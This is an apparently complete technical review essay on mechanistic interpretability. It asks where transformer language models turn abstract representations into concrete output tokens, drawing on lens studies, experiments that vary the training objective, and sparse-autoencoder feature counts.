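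Lad and colleagues counted the prediction neurons and suppression neurons in each layer. Prediction neurons appeared around the midpoint, became most common about 85% of the way through the model and then declined. Suppression neurons were most common in the last few layers, where they outnumbered prediction neurons. As prediction neurons became more common, the probabilities from the logit lens began to approach the final output much faster. In Phi-1, which had fewer prediction neurons than the other Phi models, these probabilities approached the final output more slowly.

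These neurons appear at the same depth as the conversion, but that doesn't prove they cause it, and they are a minority. Phi models had by far the most, with nearly 15% prediction neurons and 25% suppression neurons in a layer, several times the proportions in GPT-2 and Pythia. The count also doesn't account for how often each neuron is active.

Looped models pass the text through the same block of layers several times before a final block runs once. According to *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026), prediction and suppression neurons tend to sit in the final block. A neuron that raises the probability of "large" would be of little use in a block that still has to run several more times. However, one looped model, Ouro, has such neurons in its repeated block.

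Lad and colleagues tested whether neurons act in groups by training probes to predict, from the activations of 32 prediction and suppression neurons, whether the next token would end in "ing". Probes that combined several neurons beat every probe that used only one. Some also beat the model's average accuracy, though this comparison may favor the probes because they were trained only for this yes-or-no task.

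Suppression seems to be a large part of how models choose tokens. In a study of 18 models cited in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Oskin found that the contributions against the predicted token were typically seven times as large as those in its favour. That token can still end up with the highest probability if its competitors' scores are lowered more, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. Subtracting 10 from all three scores in the example with "large" and "grand" would leave every probability unchanged.

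### When the final token becomes readable

Lenses can show how far a prediction has developed at each layer, but the two main lenses measure different things. The logit lens decodes a layer's vector as if the remaining layers added nothing. This is inaccurate if those layers add something similar for every text. The tuned lens can correct for that because its trained offset can approximate the average of what they add.

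The logit lens works poorly in some models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* reports that in GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave no sensible predictions before layer 21 of 32. It also favoured some tokens over others, so its average predictions differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By comparison, the average predictions of Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differ by only 0.0068 bits. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens's top prediction was often the input token in more than half the layers.

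A trained lens could in theory use information that the model doesn't use. To test this, the same researchers found the directions with the most influence on the tuned lens at layer 18 of Pythia-410M and erased them, one by one, from the model's own vector. Directions that had more influence on the lens also tended to have more influence on the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

According to *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026), the logit lens measures how close a vector is to a form from which the model can read the answer directly, while the tuned lens estimates what the vector will become after further processing. The gap between them therefore roughly measures how much information about the next token is present but still in the wrong form. *Darkness Visible* (2026) applied both lenses to about 200,000 tokens in a 12-layer model and counted how often each lens's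 top guess was the actual next token.

| Layer | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.7% | 3.5% | 2.8 |
| 0 | 3.0% | 9.0% | 6.0 |
| 3 | 5.0% | 11.7% | 6.6 |
| 5 | 8.6% | 16.2% | 7.6 |
| 7 | 17.0% | 24.6% | 7.6 |
| 9 | 29.5% | 34.9% | 5.4 |
| 10 | 34.4% | 37.3% | 2.9 |
| 11 | 39.0% | 39.0% | 0.0 |

The second half of the network accounts for about four fifths of the total improvement when measured with the logit lens, and about two thirds with the tuned lens. So the first half contributes more to the prediction than the logit lens suggests, and the change at the midpoint that Lad and colleagues describe is probably less abrupt than it looks through that lens. The gap between the two lenses stays at 6 to 8 points until layer 8 and closes over the last three layers, as expected if those layers put the prediction into its final form.

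A model can rank the right token first at one layer and lose it by the last. With the tuned lens, the correct token was the top guess at some layer in 47% of cases but the model's final choice in only 39%, so it was found and then lost in at least 8%. *PatchLens* warns that later layers can overwrite a token that ranks first at an earlier one, and in this model they evidently do so quite often, sometimes for the worse. Some of the early successes are probably luck, since a lens that always guessed "the" would sometimes be right.

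Gupta, Yeung and colleagues found in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) that predictions read from early layers tend to favor common tokens. In the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up more than 75% of the tuned lens's top predictions, but only 33% of the model's final predictions. Later layers replaced about 60% to 80% of the early predictions. To check that the lens wasn't causing this, the researchers trained another lens that learned from the most common token a thousand times less often, and common tokens still dominated.

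The layer at which the model's final output token first ranks top depends heavily on the word. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3-8B, which both have 32 layers, it was around layer 5 for words like "the" and close to layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. "The" ranks near the top before the model has processed much of the context, so when it is also the final output, the lens records an early match. That match doesn't necessarily mean the prediction was settled by layer 5.

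The results for facts are harder to explain by frequency. Single-token answers became the top prediction at around layer 15 in Pythia and layer 20 in Llama. The first token of a longer answer, such as "New" in "New York City", took until about layer 25 in both. In three-token answers, Pythia needed about 27 layers for the first token, 20 for the second and 12 for the last. "New" begins many other names, so it is a poor match for the idea of New York City, and the model has to turn a whole entity into a fragment of its name. Once "New York" is in place, "City" is much easier to predict. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the first token takes longer because the model has to anticipate the rest of the answer.

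*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) traces a single word in more detail. Given the start of "It was the best of times, it was the worst of times", a model predicts "worst". The logit lens shows the relevant computation only in layers 9 to 11, the last three, while the tuned lens shows it six layers earlier. The paper concludes that the middle layers determine that the next word should be a superlative and an opposite, and that "worst" reaches the top rank only in the final layers. This is the clearest illustration of an abstract state becoming a word, but it is a weak example because the model may have memorised the sentence, which is the famous opening of a Dickens novel.

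### A late change in geometry

Gupta and colleagues also tested what controls the output. They took the last position's vector from a prompt about whether a review was positive or negative and patched it into a multiple-choice question. When they did this in early layers, the model still answered with A, B, C or D. Past a certain depth, it answered "positive" or "negative", so by then the vector at the last position determined at least which set of words the answer came from.

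Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, looked for the point at which the vector becomes organised around the next token. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B prompts such as "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from March is". There are 144 combinations of month and interval, and several lead to each answer.

They then changed the vectors at two positions. At the input month, they added the difference between the average vectors for two months, for example to turn "March" into "May". At the last position, they added the difference between the average vectors for prompts with two different answers. The first change affected the answer mainly when made in the first two thirds of the layers, and the second mainly when made in the last third.

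That division alone is weak evidence about the form of the vectors, because it would also appear if information simply moved from one position to the other. Changing the information about "March" at its source no longer affects the answer once attention has copied it to the last position, and the last position contains no answer to change until the model has computed one.

Haim and McNamee also changed a vector's direction while keeping its length, or its length while keeping its direction. In the last third of the layers, changing the direction at the last position was still enough to steer which month the model favoured. Changing the direction at the input tokens failed in every layer, and changing only the length failed everywhere.

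They explain this with the output formula. If $\hat{h}$ is the direction of the final vector and $\lVert h \rVert$ its length, then

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\lVert h \rVert \, W_U \hat{h}\right)$$

The vector's direction determines the order of the tokens, and its length affects only how far apart their probabilities are. Doubling the vector (1.5, 0.2, 0) would raise "large" from 0.60 to 0.69, but no change of length could put "grand" ahead. In real models even that effect largely disappears, because they rescale the vector to a standard length just before the unembedding. The failure of the length-only changes is therefore unsurprising, at least in the last layers, and the success of the direction-only changes is more informative.

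Haim and McNamee also compared vectors from a thousand Wikipedia passages. In early layers, the angle between two vectors for different tokens was unrelated to how similar the model's predictions were. In the last third of the layers, vectors at smaller angles led to more similar predictions. When all the vectors came from the same token, a full stop, the relationship strengthened gradually with depth. The change looks sharp partly because differences between input tokens hide the prediction in the earlier layers.

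Other studies put the start of the conversion at different depths. Prediction neurons appear around the midpoint, Haim and McNamee's prediction phase starts about two thirds of the way through, and the "output space" of Wendler and colleagues starts only at 0.89 of the way through. Researchers studying J-space describe late "motor" layers. These depths can differ because a model can begin to favour certain tokens well before its vectors are organised mainly around them.

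The calendar task can't show whether the late vectors encode an idea or a word, because each month has only one name in an English prompt. Running the same intervention between English and French prompts would help. If a vector from an English prompt made the model answer "juillet" to a French prompt, the vector would carry the month, and if the model answered "July", the vector would carry the English word as well. Late patches by Dumas and colleagues transferred the Italian word along with the concept, which suggests that the late calendar vectors also carry the word.

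## Is it the need to output tokens that pushes abstraction into the middle?

The usual explanation for a peak in the middle is that the last layers have to produce a token. Researchers can test this by changing what a network has to output. If the explanation is right, a network that outputs something abstract, such as the category of a picture or the gist of a sentence, should have its most abstract representations near the end, because its last layers don't have to produce anything concrete.

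The hypothesis concerns only the decline in abstraction after the peak. Any network that starts from words or pixels needs some layers to build an abstract representation, so abstraction should rise from the first layer whatever the network outputs.

### Category labels and pixels

An early form of the argument comes from image models. In *Generative Pretraining from Pixels* (2020), Chen, Radford and colleagues trained a network almost identical to GPT-2 on pictures instead of text. They shrank each picture to as little as 32 by 32 pixels and reduced its colours to a palette of 512. At the smallest size, each picture became a sequence of 1,024 tokens. The model learned to predict each pixel from the ones before it, without labels. The researchers then averaged each layer's vectors over the picture and trained a linear probe on the result to recognise what the picture showed, such as a frog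 or a truck.

In the 48-layer version, the probes became more accurate up to about the middle layer and then got worse. On CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten categories, the best layer scored 96.3% and the final layer scored 2.4 points lower. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model may work in two phases, first combining information from the surrounding pixels into a representation of the whole image, then using it to predict the next pixel. The drop is small, though, so the last layers still contain most of the information about the category.

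In image classifiers, by contrast, which learn from labels, the vectors usually get better with depth, and the best are the last ones, which produce the final scores. Chen and colleagues point out that this is partly true by construction. A classifier computes its scores from the last vector with a single linear step, so if the classifier is accurate, a linear probe on that vector must be accurate too. These vectors also tend to work well for classification tasks that the network wasn't trained on, which is more informative.

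The pixel model's late layers can represent categories when they are trained to. Chen and colleagues retrained the whole model to classify pictures, attaching the classifier either to the best middle layer or to the end. The model trained faster with the classifier in the middle but eventually did better with it at the end.

More recently, Skean and colleagues compared five transformers on the same test, recognising the content of ImageNet photographs. ViT learned from labels, and DINOv2 learned to give altered copies of a picture similar vectors. BEiT and MAE learned to restore hidden patches of a picture, and AIM learned to predict the next patch. Accuracy kept rising towards the last layers in every model except AIM, where it peaked at an intermediate layer.

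ViT, DINOv2 and AIM fit the hypothesis, but BEiT and MAE have to restore concrete patches and still show no decline in their late layers. MAE is easy to explain because it passes its vectors to a separate decoder that restores the patches. BEiT has no such decoder, so its result is hard to reconcile with the hypothesis. Skean and colleagues conclude that the decline depends on left-to-right prediction.

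The token hypothesis could also account for BEiT if the pressure to be concrete acts only on vectors that the training objective scores. Training scores BEiT only on the hidden patches, so the vectors at visible patches never have to produce an output, whereas a left-to-right model has to produce one at every position. The five models also differ in training data and other details, so this comparison can't distinguish between the two explanations.

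### One architecture, three objectives

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) ran a better controlled experiment on text in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*. They trained six-layer transformers on the same sentences from the same starting weights, and changed only the objective. One model predicted the next token, and another restored tokens that had been hidden or replaced. The third was a translation system's encoder, which reads the source sentence and passes its vectors to a separate decoder that writes the translation.

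To find out how much each layer retained about a token, they sorted its vectors for the 1,000 most frequent tokens into 10,000 clusters. If $T$ is the token and $C$ the cluster, the mutual information is

$$I(T;C) = \sum_{t,c} p(t,c)\,\log \frac{p(t,c)}{p(t)\,p(c)}$$

It is zero if the cluster gives no information about the token. It would be about 10 bits if the cluster always identified the token and all 1,000 tokens were equally common.

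| Objective | Information about the current token | What the top layer has to support |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next token | falls with depth | scores for the next token |
| Restore tokens | falls, then recovers in the top two layers | scores for the token at the same position |
| Translate (encoder) | falls much less | a decoder that reads all positions |

The vectors move away from a word and back again most clearly in the model trained to restore tokens. Voita and colleagues describe a stage in which the vectors absorb context and become more general, followed by one that rebuilds the token. They infer that the recovered information comes from other positions, but it could also have stayed in the vectors throughout, in directions too weak to affect the clusters.

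This model showed the recovery even for tokens that the researchers hadn't altered. That is consistent with the narrower hypothesis, because the model was also trained to output some tokens it could see, and nothing in the input marked which ones. In BEiT, by contrast, visible patches never count toward the loss.

In the next-token model, information other than word identity can also rise and fall across the layers. Voita and colleagues looked at grammatical tags that specify what a word combines with on its left and on its right. Information about the left-hand part built up over the first layers, then declined as the model built up information about the right-hand part, which depends on words still to come. So the upper layers also lose general grammatical information when it is no longer useful for predicting the next token.

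The translation encoder never has to output a token, and its vectors changed less and less from one layer to the next. Voita and colleagues connect this with a 2018 study by Blevins and colleagues, which tested how well each layer of an older, non-transformer kind of network supports labelling phrases. Performance improved up to a certain layer and then declined in a language model, but kept improving up to the top layer in a translation encoder.

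Grammatical information no longer fell once the need to output tokens was removed, which supports the hypothesis about the decline. But the top of the encoder isn't the most abstract layer by every standard. The encoder kept most of the information about each word's identity because the decoder needs it to choose a translation.

Evidence from brain recordings is less clear. López-Cardona and colleagues describe a study by Aw and Toneva of four text models, each with an encoder and a decoder. Further training improved the models' match with brain activity in intermediate layers or across the whole depth, but the match never peaked in the final layer. This result is hard to count for or against the hypothesis because only the decoder outputs tokens.

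### Retraining a model to output a meaning

Search engines and similar tools often need one vector for a whole text, with similar vectors for texts about the same thing. Developers usually make these embedding models by retraining a language model. This allows a direct test of whether the need to output tokens pushes abstraction into the middle, because the architecture and starting weights stay the same while the output changes from a token to something closer to a meaning.

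González-Márquez, Berens and Kobak (2025), in *Cropping outperforms dropout as an augmentation strategy for self-supervised training*, did this with MPNet, a 12-layer model originally trained on individual tokens. They took 24,347 abstracts of scientific papers and cut two passages out of each, every passage two sentences long. Training rewarded the model for giving passages from one abstract similar vectors. For a passage $a_i$ and its partner $p_i$, the loss is

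$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(a_i, p_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\mathrm{sim}(a_i, p_j)/\tau}}$$

where sim is the cosine and the sum runs over the 64 partners in the batch. With $\tau = 0.05$, the value the researchers used, a cosine higher by 0.2 makes a partner count about 55 times as much.

One training pass over the abstracts raised the model's average score on a set of standard embedding tasks from 38.9% to 51.8%. The researchers also measured how well each layer grouped papers by subject, by checking the subjects of each paper's ten nearest neighbours. The early layers' scores hardly changed, and the gain grew towards the top. In the retrained model, quality rose steeply up to layer 12 with each of six text collections. Retraining only the last two layers worked almost as well as retraining all twelve.

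This result is the cleanest evidence that the training objective controls what the last layers do. It is weaker evidence that abstraction moved there from the middle, because MPNet had no middle peak before retraining. Its embedding layer, which only looks up tokens, grouped the papers best. The average of a paper's words is already a good guide to its subject. The test also measures almost exactly what the training optimized, so the last layer should be expected to improve.

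The researchers also trained a network with random starting weights in the same way. Its quality rose until about halfway up, then levelled off without falling. The hypothesis predicts this pattern for an abstract output, but the pattern also means that the upper half of the network added little for this task.

Mohr, Dujany and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders*, tested something closer to invariance by asking embedding models to match noun phrases with their paraphrases. In half of the 4,000 pairs, the two phrases shared essentially no words. One of the models was again MPNet, in a version its developers had retrained on over a billion pairs of related texts. They compared layers 5 to 12 by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the position of the correct answer in the model's list.

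Layer 12 was far better than layers 5 to 7. Mohr and colleagues then trained the model further on 3.3 million pairs of synonyms and definitions, which made the earlier layers worse. Combining the last four layers was not consistently better than using the last one alone. The same pattern held in the other embedding models they tested. So when a model's output represents meaning, the last layer can be the best for recognising that two phrases mean the same thing.

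However, a model can score well on paraphrases without fully capturing their meaning. Before the extra training, the same model tended to rate a term as more similar to a negated version of its definition than to the correct one, scoring 0.470 at telling them apart, where 0.5 is chance. The extra training, which included negated definitions as wrong answers, raised this score to 0.980. An embedding model may therefore represent a phrase's topic but not what it claims.

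Results from larger models are mixed. In the embedding models that Rizwan and colleagues tested, scores stayed flat or rose slowly at the depths where ordinary language models dipped, and then climbed sharply. *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think* (2026) examined models that search documents containing images. In jina-embeddings-v4, the final layer beat every intermediate one by more than 2.5 points. But an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model did best at layer 28 of 36, and a smaller one did best at layer 20 of 28, though that layer beat the final one by only 0.06 points. Every score in this test came partly from the final layer, which makes the layers look more alike than they are.

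The need to output a token might affect only the last layer or two, whereas the hypothesis is usually about the middle layers. *ReverseEOL* (2026) uses prompts to extract vectors from language models without retraining them, and compares layers on how well they rate the similarity of two sentences. The last layer was consistently worse than the best one, but the layer just below it was best or nearly best. In a 32-layer model, that second-to-last layer is at a relative depth of 0.97.

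One of the two kinds of prompt asks the model to sum up the sentence in one word. This probably helps the late layers, because the token the model is preparing to output is then a summary of the meaning. If so, the result supports a more precise version of the hypothesis, in which the effect of having to output tokens depends on how closely the next token is tied to the general meaning. In ordinary text, the next token often depends on little of that meaning. After "New York", for instance, the model can predict "City" without representing what the article is about.

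### Designs that need no token at every step

Some newer designs let a model compute for longer before it chooses a token, which lets researchers vary the pressure to output tokens inside a single model. Better scores from such a design wouldn't show where its abstract representations are.

Recurrent-depth models, such as the one Geiping and colleagues described in 2025, have three parts. The first block of layers turns tokens into an internal state, the middle block runs on that state many times, and the last block turns the result into scores for the next token. The looped models whose prediction and suppression neurons are mostly in the final block have the same general design. We would expect to find those neurons there if the hypothesis were right, but the result is less surprising than it would be in an ordinary transformer because the designers had already separated the final block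 from the loop.

Looped models would also allow a test that ordinary models don't. A researcher could run the middle block 4, 16 or 64 times and measure how similar the vectors for a sentence and its translation are after each pass. If the need to output tokens causes the decline in similarity, the drop should come in the last block, however many passes there are. If similarity falls after a fixed number of passes, before the last block has run, the loop itself must be the cause.

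A model that reasons in text has to choose a token after every step and read it back in. In Coconut, a method Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, the model instead uses its last layer's vector directly as the next input for several steps, then goes back to writing text. The same last layer therefore has to produce a token at some positions but not at others.

If the hypothesis is right, the last layer should stay about as abstract as the middle ones during the silent steps and become concrete again when the answer begins. Skean and colleagues suggest that their layer measurements would be useful for models of this kind, but they didn't apply them to one. One complication is that the first layer normally receives token embeddings, so a vector fed back into it may have to resemble one. The input would then still put some pressure on the silent steps to stay close to tokens, even without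 pressure from the output.

Meta's Large Concept Model removes tokens from the main network. A fixed encoder turns each sentence into a vector in a space that many languages share, the main network predicts the vector of the next sentence, and a fixed decoder turns that vector into words. Since the main network outputs a meaning, the hypothesis predicts no decline in its last layers. But its input is also a meaning, so its invariance could be high from the first layer to the last, and we could learn little from a flat curve about why ordinary models have a peak. The most abstract part of the whole system is in the middle, between the encoder and the decoder, because its designers put it there.

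### Other possible causes of the peak

A peak in the middle has at least four other possible explanations. They make different predictions about what happens to abstraction in the last layers when the output changes.

| Proposed cause | If the output is a token | If the output is abstract |
|---|---|---|
| The need to output tokens | declines | doesn't decline |
| Left-to-right prediction | declines | declines if the model still predicts from left to right |
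| Depth needed to combine information | levels off | levels off |
| Residual connections | same curve in both cases | same curve in both cases |
| Late layers that do little | levels off | levels off |

The depth explanation is that combining words into phrases and phrases into ideas takes several steps, so the most abstract representations can't form in the first layers. This is almost certainly true, and it explains why abstraction rises. It also fits the network trained from random weights, which levelled off halfway. But it doesn't explain a decline, because combining information doesn't undo itself. The steps needed to combine information could determine where the peak lies, while the need to output tokens could explain why the peak doesn't last until the end. The peak could then come at almost any depth, depending on how many layers the model needs for the rise and for preparing its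 output.

Skean and colleagues present evidence that residual connections play a role. They measured prompt entropy after each part of a layer and found that the drop in the middle appears mainly after the model adds the result back to the residual stream. The outputs of the attention heads and MLPs were much less compressed before that step. But low prompt entropy is a poor sign of abstraction, because a single very long vector can cause it. ViT, DINOv2 and the embedding models also have residual connections, and their last layers don't show the same decline, so residual connections alone can't be enough to cause that decline.

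They can affect how the decline looks, though. Suppose the vectors for a sentence and its translation share a part of length $c$ for the meaning, and each also has a part of length $t$ for its own next token. If these parts are all at right angles to one another, the cosine between the two vectors is

$$\cos = \frac{c^2}{c^2 + t^2}$$

If $c$ stays at 1 while the late layers raise $t$ from 0.5 to 2, the cosine falls from 0.8 to 0.2, although the model has lost none of the meaning. Some of the decline that researchers measure by comparing translations could be this kind of dilution. In the pixel model, the probe's small loss in accuracy also suggests that the late layers mostly add to what was there instead of erasing it. If a probe for meaning worked equally well in the middle and late layers while the cosine fell, that would be good evidence for dilution.

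The last explanation is that late layers might do little because it is hard to train them to have much influence. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so the stream tends to grow, and an addition of fixed size then changes its direction less. If the embedding and every addition had length 1 and were at right angles to everything before, layer 1 would turn the vector by 45 degrees, layer 4 by 27 and layer 25 by 11. This could explain why a curve flattens, but not why it falls. It also fits badly with MPNet, where retraining just the last two layers produced nearly all of the improvement.

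González-Márquez, Berens and Kobak mention a more general form of the output hypothesis, which comes from a 2023 study of self-supervised training by Bordes and colleagues. On this view, quality peaks before the last layer whenever the training objective differs from the test task, whether or not the test task is abstract. Performance on a test of concrete details could peak early in a network trained to output categories, just as performance on a test of categories peaks early in a network trained to output pixels. González-Márquez and colleagues note that this can't be the full explanation, because MPNet's best layer before retraining was sometimes the embedding layer instead of one in the middle.

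The mismatch view probably fits the evidence best. The need to output tokens explains why an ordinary model's last layer is seldom its best at representing meaning, but it gives no reason to expect the best layer to be halfway through. *ReverseEOL* suggests that a suitable prompt can preserve the useful information almost to the last layer.

Whether left-to-right prediction causes a decline of its own remains unresolved. An experiment could separate its effect from that of outputting tokens by training the same left-to-right transformer twice on the same multilingual text, once to predict the next token and once to predict a vector for the meaning of the next sentence. Both versions would have to read ordinary tokens, unlike the Large Concept Model. If the representations of translations became less similar in the last layers of the first version only, the need to output tokens would be the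 cause. If this happened in both versions, left-to-right prediction would be the better explanation.

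## Does exact phrasing need more features than a general idea?

Having to output tokens may make the last layers concrete, but it isn't obvious whether being concrete takes more features or fewer. One argument is that it takes more, because exact phrasing requires information that the general idea doesn't supply. For example, "the raven died", "the raven is dead" and "the raven has passed away" express the same idea, and the model must have the information to choose between them by the time it produces a token. By this argument, the layers nearest the output should hold more features than the middle layers, and more specific ones.

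This argument seems to have no standard published version. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) come close to it in an appendix to *The Grounding Gap*. They found more noun-specific features in the second half of a model than in the first, and took this as a sign that the model was starting to select the next word.

The argument is compatible with the middle layers being the most abstract, though they would be abstract because they hold fewer features. It fits poorly with the results on intrinsic dimension, which is usually highest well before the last layers, but whether the two conflict depends on what "more features" means.

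### Three quantities

A layer's dictionary size is the number of different features it can represent across all texts. The number of features active at once is how many the layer uses for a single token. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways in which the layer's vectors vary. These three measures can differ widely, as two hypothetical layers show.

| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
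| What a vector represents | one of 10,000 nouns, more or less strongly | 20 properties, each with its own strength |
| Dictionary size | 10,000 | 20 |
| Features active at once | 1 | 20 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 1 | 20 |

Layer A has 500 times as many features as layer B. But with enough texts for each noun, a vector's nearest neighbours all represent the same noun and differ only in strength, so the intrinsic dimension is 1. Feature count and intrinsic dimension also differ greatly in real models. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million entries, of which fewer than 300 were active per token on average. Estimates of intrinsic dimension in other models are in the tens.

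The argument from wording supports, at most, a larger dictionary of features near the output. A layer that distinguishes ravens, rooks and crows needs more features than one that only has "bird", but it can still represent each bird with one active feature. So a late layer could have many more features than a middle one and still have a lower intrinsic dimension.

### One bird feature or many

The number of features found in a layer depends on the sparse autoencoder's capacity, as with the "San Francisco" entries in the Sonnet study. With more capacity, an autoencoder can divide a general feature into several specific ones, which researchers call feature splitting. On Patel's podcast, Bricken gave the example of a single bird feature that splits into separate features for ravens, eagles and sparrows. The specific features usually point in roughly the same direction as the general one.

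In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained autoencoders of many sizes, from 512 to 131,072 features, on the same layer of 512 neurons. The 256-fold difference in the number of features therefore comes entirely from the size the researchers chose for each autoencoder. They took no position on whether the model is really composed of features or whether features are just a convenient description.

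Some of the fine distinctions are real. The team found three features for Base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits that is common in web addresses. One responded to digits and one to letters, but nobody could explain the third until a colleague noticed that it fired on strings that decode into ordinary text. Nobody had trained the autoencoder to make that distinction. But Bricken warned that a large enough dictionary might start to fit noise, or patterns in the data that the model doesn't use.

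*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) gives a formal definition. Let $\theta$ be the set of inputs that activate a broad entry, and $\theta_1, \ldots, \theta_r$ the sets that activate the specific ones. The broad entry has split if

$$\theta \approx \bigcup_{j=1}^{r} \theta_j, \qquad \theta_j \cap \theta_l \approx \emptyset \quad (j \neq l)$$

In other words, the specific entries together cover the same inputs as the broad one and hardly overlap.

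The training penalty makes a larger dictionary less likely to keep "bird" and add "raven" beside it. Suppose the model represents a raven as $b + r$, a bird direction plus a raven direction, like "dog" and "corgi" earlier, and that the two have length 1 and are at right angles. An autoencoder with separate entries for $b$ and $r$ needs two active entries with a total strength of 2 to reconstruct this vector. A single entry that points along $b + r$ reconstructs it with a strength of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The single entry has a lower penalty whether the penalty is on the number of active entries or on their total strength.

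This can produce a result called absorption. If ravens are common enough in the training text to get their own entry but other birds aren't, the "bird" entry may fire for herons and sparrows but not for ravens, because the "raven" entry already includes the bird direction. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) attributes such results to the pressure for sparsity. A researcher who sees that the "bird" entry doesn't fire could conclude that the layer doesn't represent a raven as a bird, even though the model's own vector contains the full bird direction.

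Splitting and absorption both make a layer look more specific than it is, while a small dictionary makes it look less specific. Raw feature counts are therefore comparable between layers only if the dictionaries are the same size and were trained similarly. Even then, the autoencoder may split features more readily in one layer than in another.

### Counting nouns in Gemma

Chlapanis and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether language models connect abstract words with senses and emotions as people do. To find suitable features, they had one model write ten riddle-like sentences for each of 426 nouns, each ending in that noun. One sentence for "surprise" was about friends who seem to have forgotten a birthday and then jump out of the dark. The researchers removed the noun, gave the rest to another model, Google's Gemma-3-4B, and recorded which autoencoder features were active at the last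 remaining token, just before Gemma would produce the noun.

They took each feature's median activation over each noun's sentences. A feature entered the wider count if its median was above zero for at least one noun. It counted as a candidate for a category, such as social or sensory words, if its median was above zero for at least five nouns in that category.

| Part of Gemma-3-4B | Features active for at least one noun | Candidates for a category |
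|---|---|---|
| Before layers 15–17 | few | few |
| Layer 17 (relative depth 0.50) | about 1,500 | slightly more than before |
| Layer 24 (0.71) | about 3,500 | about the same |
| Last layer | about 3,500 | sudden increase |

The rise from 1,500 to 3,500 is what we would expect if exact phrasing needs more features than a general idea. The paper's example features from layers 22 and 29 come from dictionaries of about 16,000 entries, so a change in dictionary size probably isn't the cause. But the count stops growing at layer 24, with nearly a third of the layers left, and the only late jump is in the features that are supposed to be general.

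Chlapanis and colleagues say that features active for only one noun may be specific to that noun or may have fired at random. Layer 24 has about eight features for every noun in the test, many more than are needed to tell the nouns apart.

Taking the median also limits the count to features that are active in about half or more of the riddles for a noun. The riddles for "surprise" have different wording and describe different situations, so layer 10 could have just as many active features as layer 24 but a lower count, if most of its features differed from riddle to riddle. The rise between layers 17 and 24 therefore means that different contexts for the same noun share more features, which is a form of invariance that increases in the second half of the model. The test can't show whether the contexts converge on the idea of a surprise or on the token "surprise", because each riddle has only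 one right answer.

The category counts are even less reliable. A feature can be a candidate for the social category even if it is also active for other nouns. The word "a" often comes just before the missing noun, so a feature for "a" could qualify in every category. The sentence writer also had instructions to fit most riddles to their category's theme, so some candidates may respond to the sentence's theme and have little to do with the coming noun.

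*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) counts features differently, giving less weight to rarely used ones. It calculates an entropy from how activity is distributed over the features. The usual way to turn an entropy $H$ into an effective number of features is $e^H$, which counts two features that account for 99% and 1% of the activity as 1.06 features. In one early MLP of Pythia-70M, 21,000 features were active on some text, but the effective number was 5,600.

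That number grew in the early layers, shrank in the middle ones, grew again, and fell at the end. The second rise fits the argument from wording fairly well. However, the highest counts came before the middle rather than near the output. Pythia-70M also has just six layers, so "the middle" is a layer or two.

### Features in networks that have learned nothing

Researchers often defend a dictionary by showing that people or language models can say what its entries respond to. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether this shows that the model has learned those features. They trained autoencoders on vectors from Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on vectors from copies in which they had replaced the trained weights with random numbers of a similar size.

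For 100 entries from each autoencoder, a language model wrote a description based on texts that activated the entry. It then used the description to judge whether highlighted tokens in other texts activated the entry too. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. In the smallest models, the trained version scored noticeably better, and the researchers note that Bricken and colleagues also found a clear difference in a one-layer transformer.

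A random network can do so well because it gives each token a consistent starting vector, and later layers preserve enough of that vector to identify the token. An autoencoder can then devote an entry to "raven", and "fires on the word raven" is an easy description to write and check. When the researchers used fresh noise for every token, so that "raven" had a different starting vector each time it appeared, the scores fell to about chance.

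Heap and colleagues did find one clear difference between the trained and random models. For each entry, they calculated the entropy of its activity over different tokens, much as Yuan and Su did for forms. The entropy is 0 for an entry that fires only on "raven" and about 2.1 for one that fires equally on eight tokens. It increased with depth in the trained models. In the random models it was generally lower and didn't increase, so their entries stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

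This increase is good evidence that training makes features less dependent on the current token, but it provides little evidence about whether late features are tied to the next token. A late feature that makes the model more likely to predict "raven" might fire on "the", "a", "black" and "dead", which would give it high entropy even though its effect on the output is about as specific as possible.

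Two of the three quantities, dictionary size and the number of active features, often can't be compared across layers because researchers fix them in advance. In this study, every autoencoder's dictionary had 64 times as many entries as the vector had numbers, and exactly 32 entries were active for each token. Both values would be the same in the middle layers and at the end, whatever the model was doing. Comparing how accurately 32 features reconstruct the vector in each layer would tell us more.

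No one appears to have repeated the noun count on a version of Gemma with random weights. Such a network couldn't solve the riddles, so any features the riddles shared in it would have to come from the surface of the text. Subtracting the number of those features from the trained model's count would better estimate how many features the trained model uses for the upcoming noun.

### How much information does a wording take?

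Even a perfect count would leave a problem with the argument, because the model outputs one token at a time, so the last layer never has to hold the whole phrase at a single position. Even with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each choice carries at most about 17 bits. If an idea has 1,000 equally likely wordings of 20 tokens each, choosing one takes about 10 bits in total, or an average of half a bit per token.

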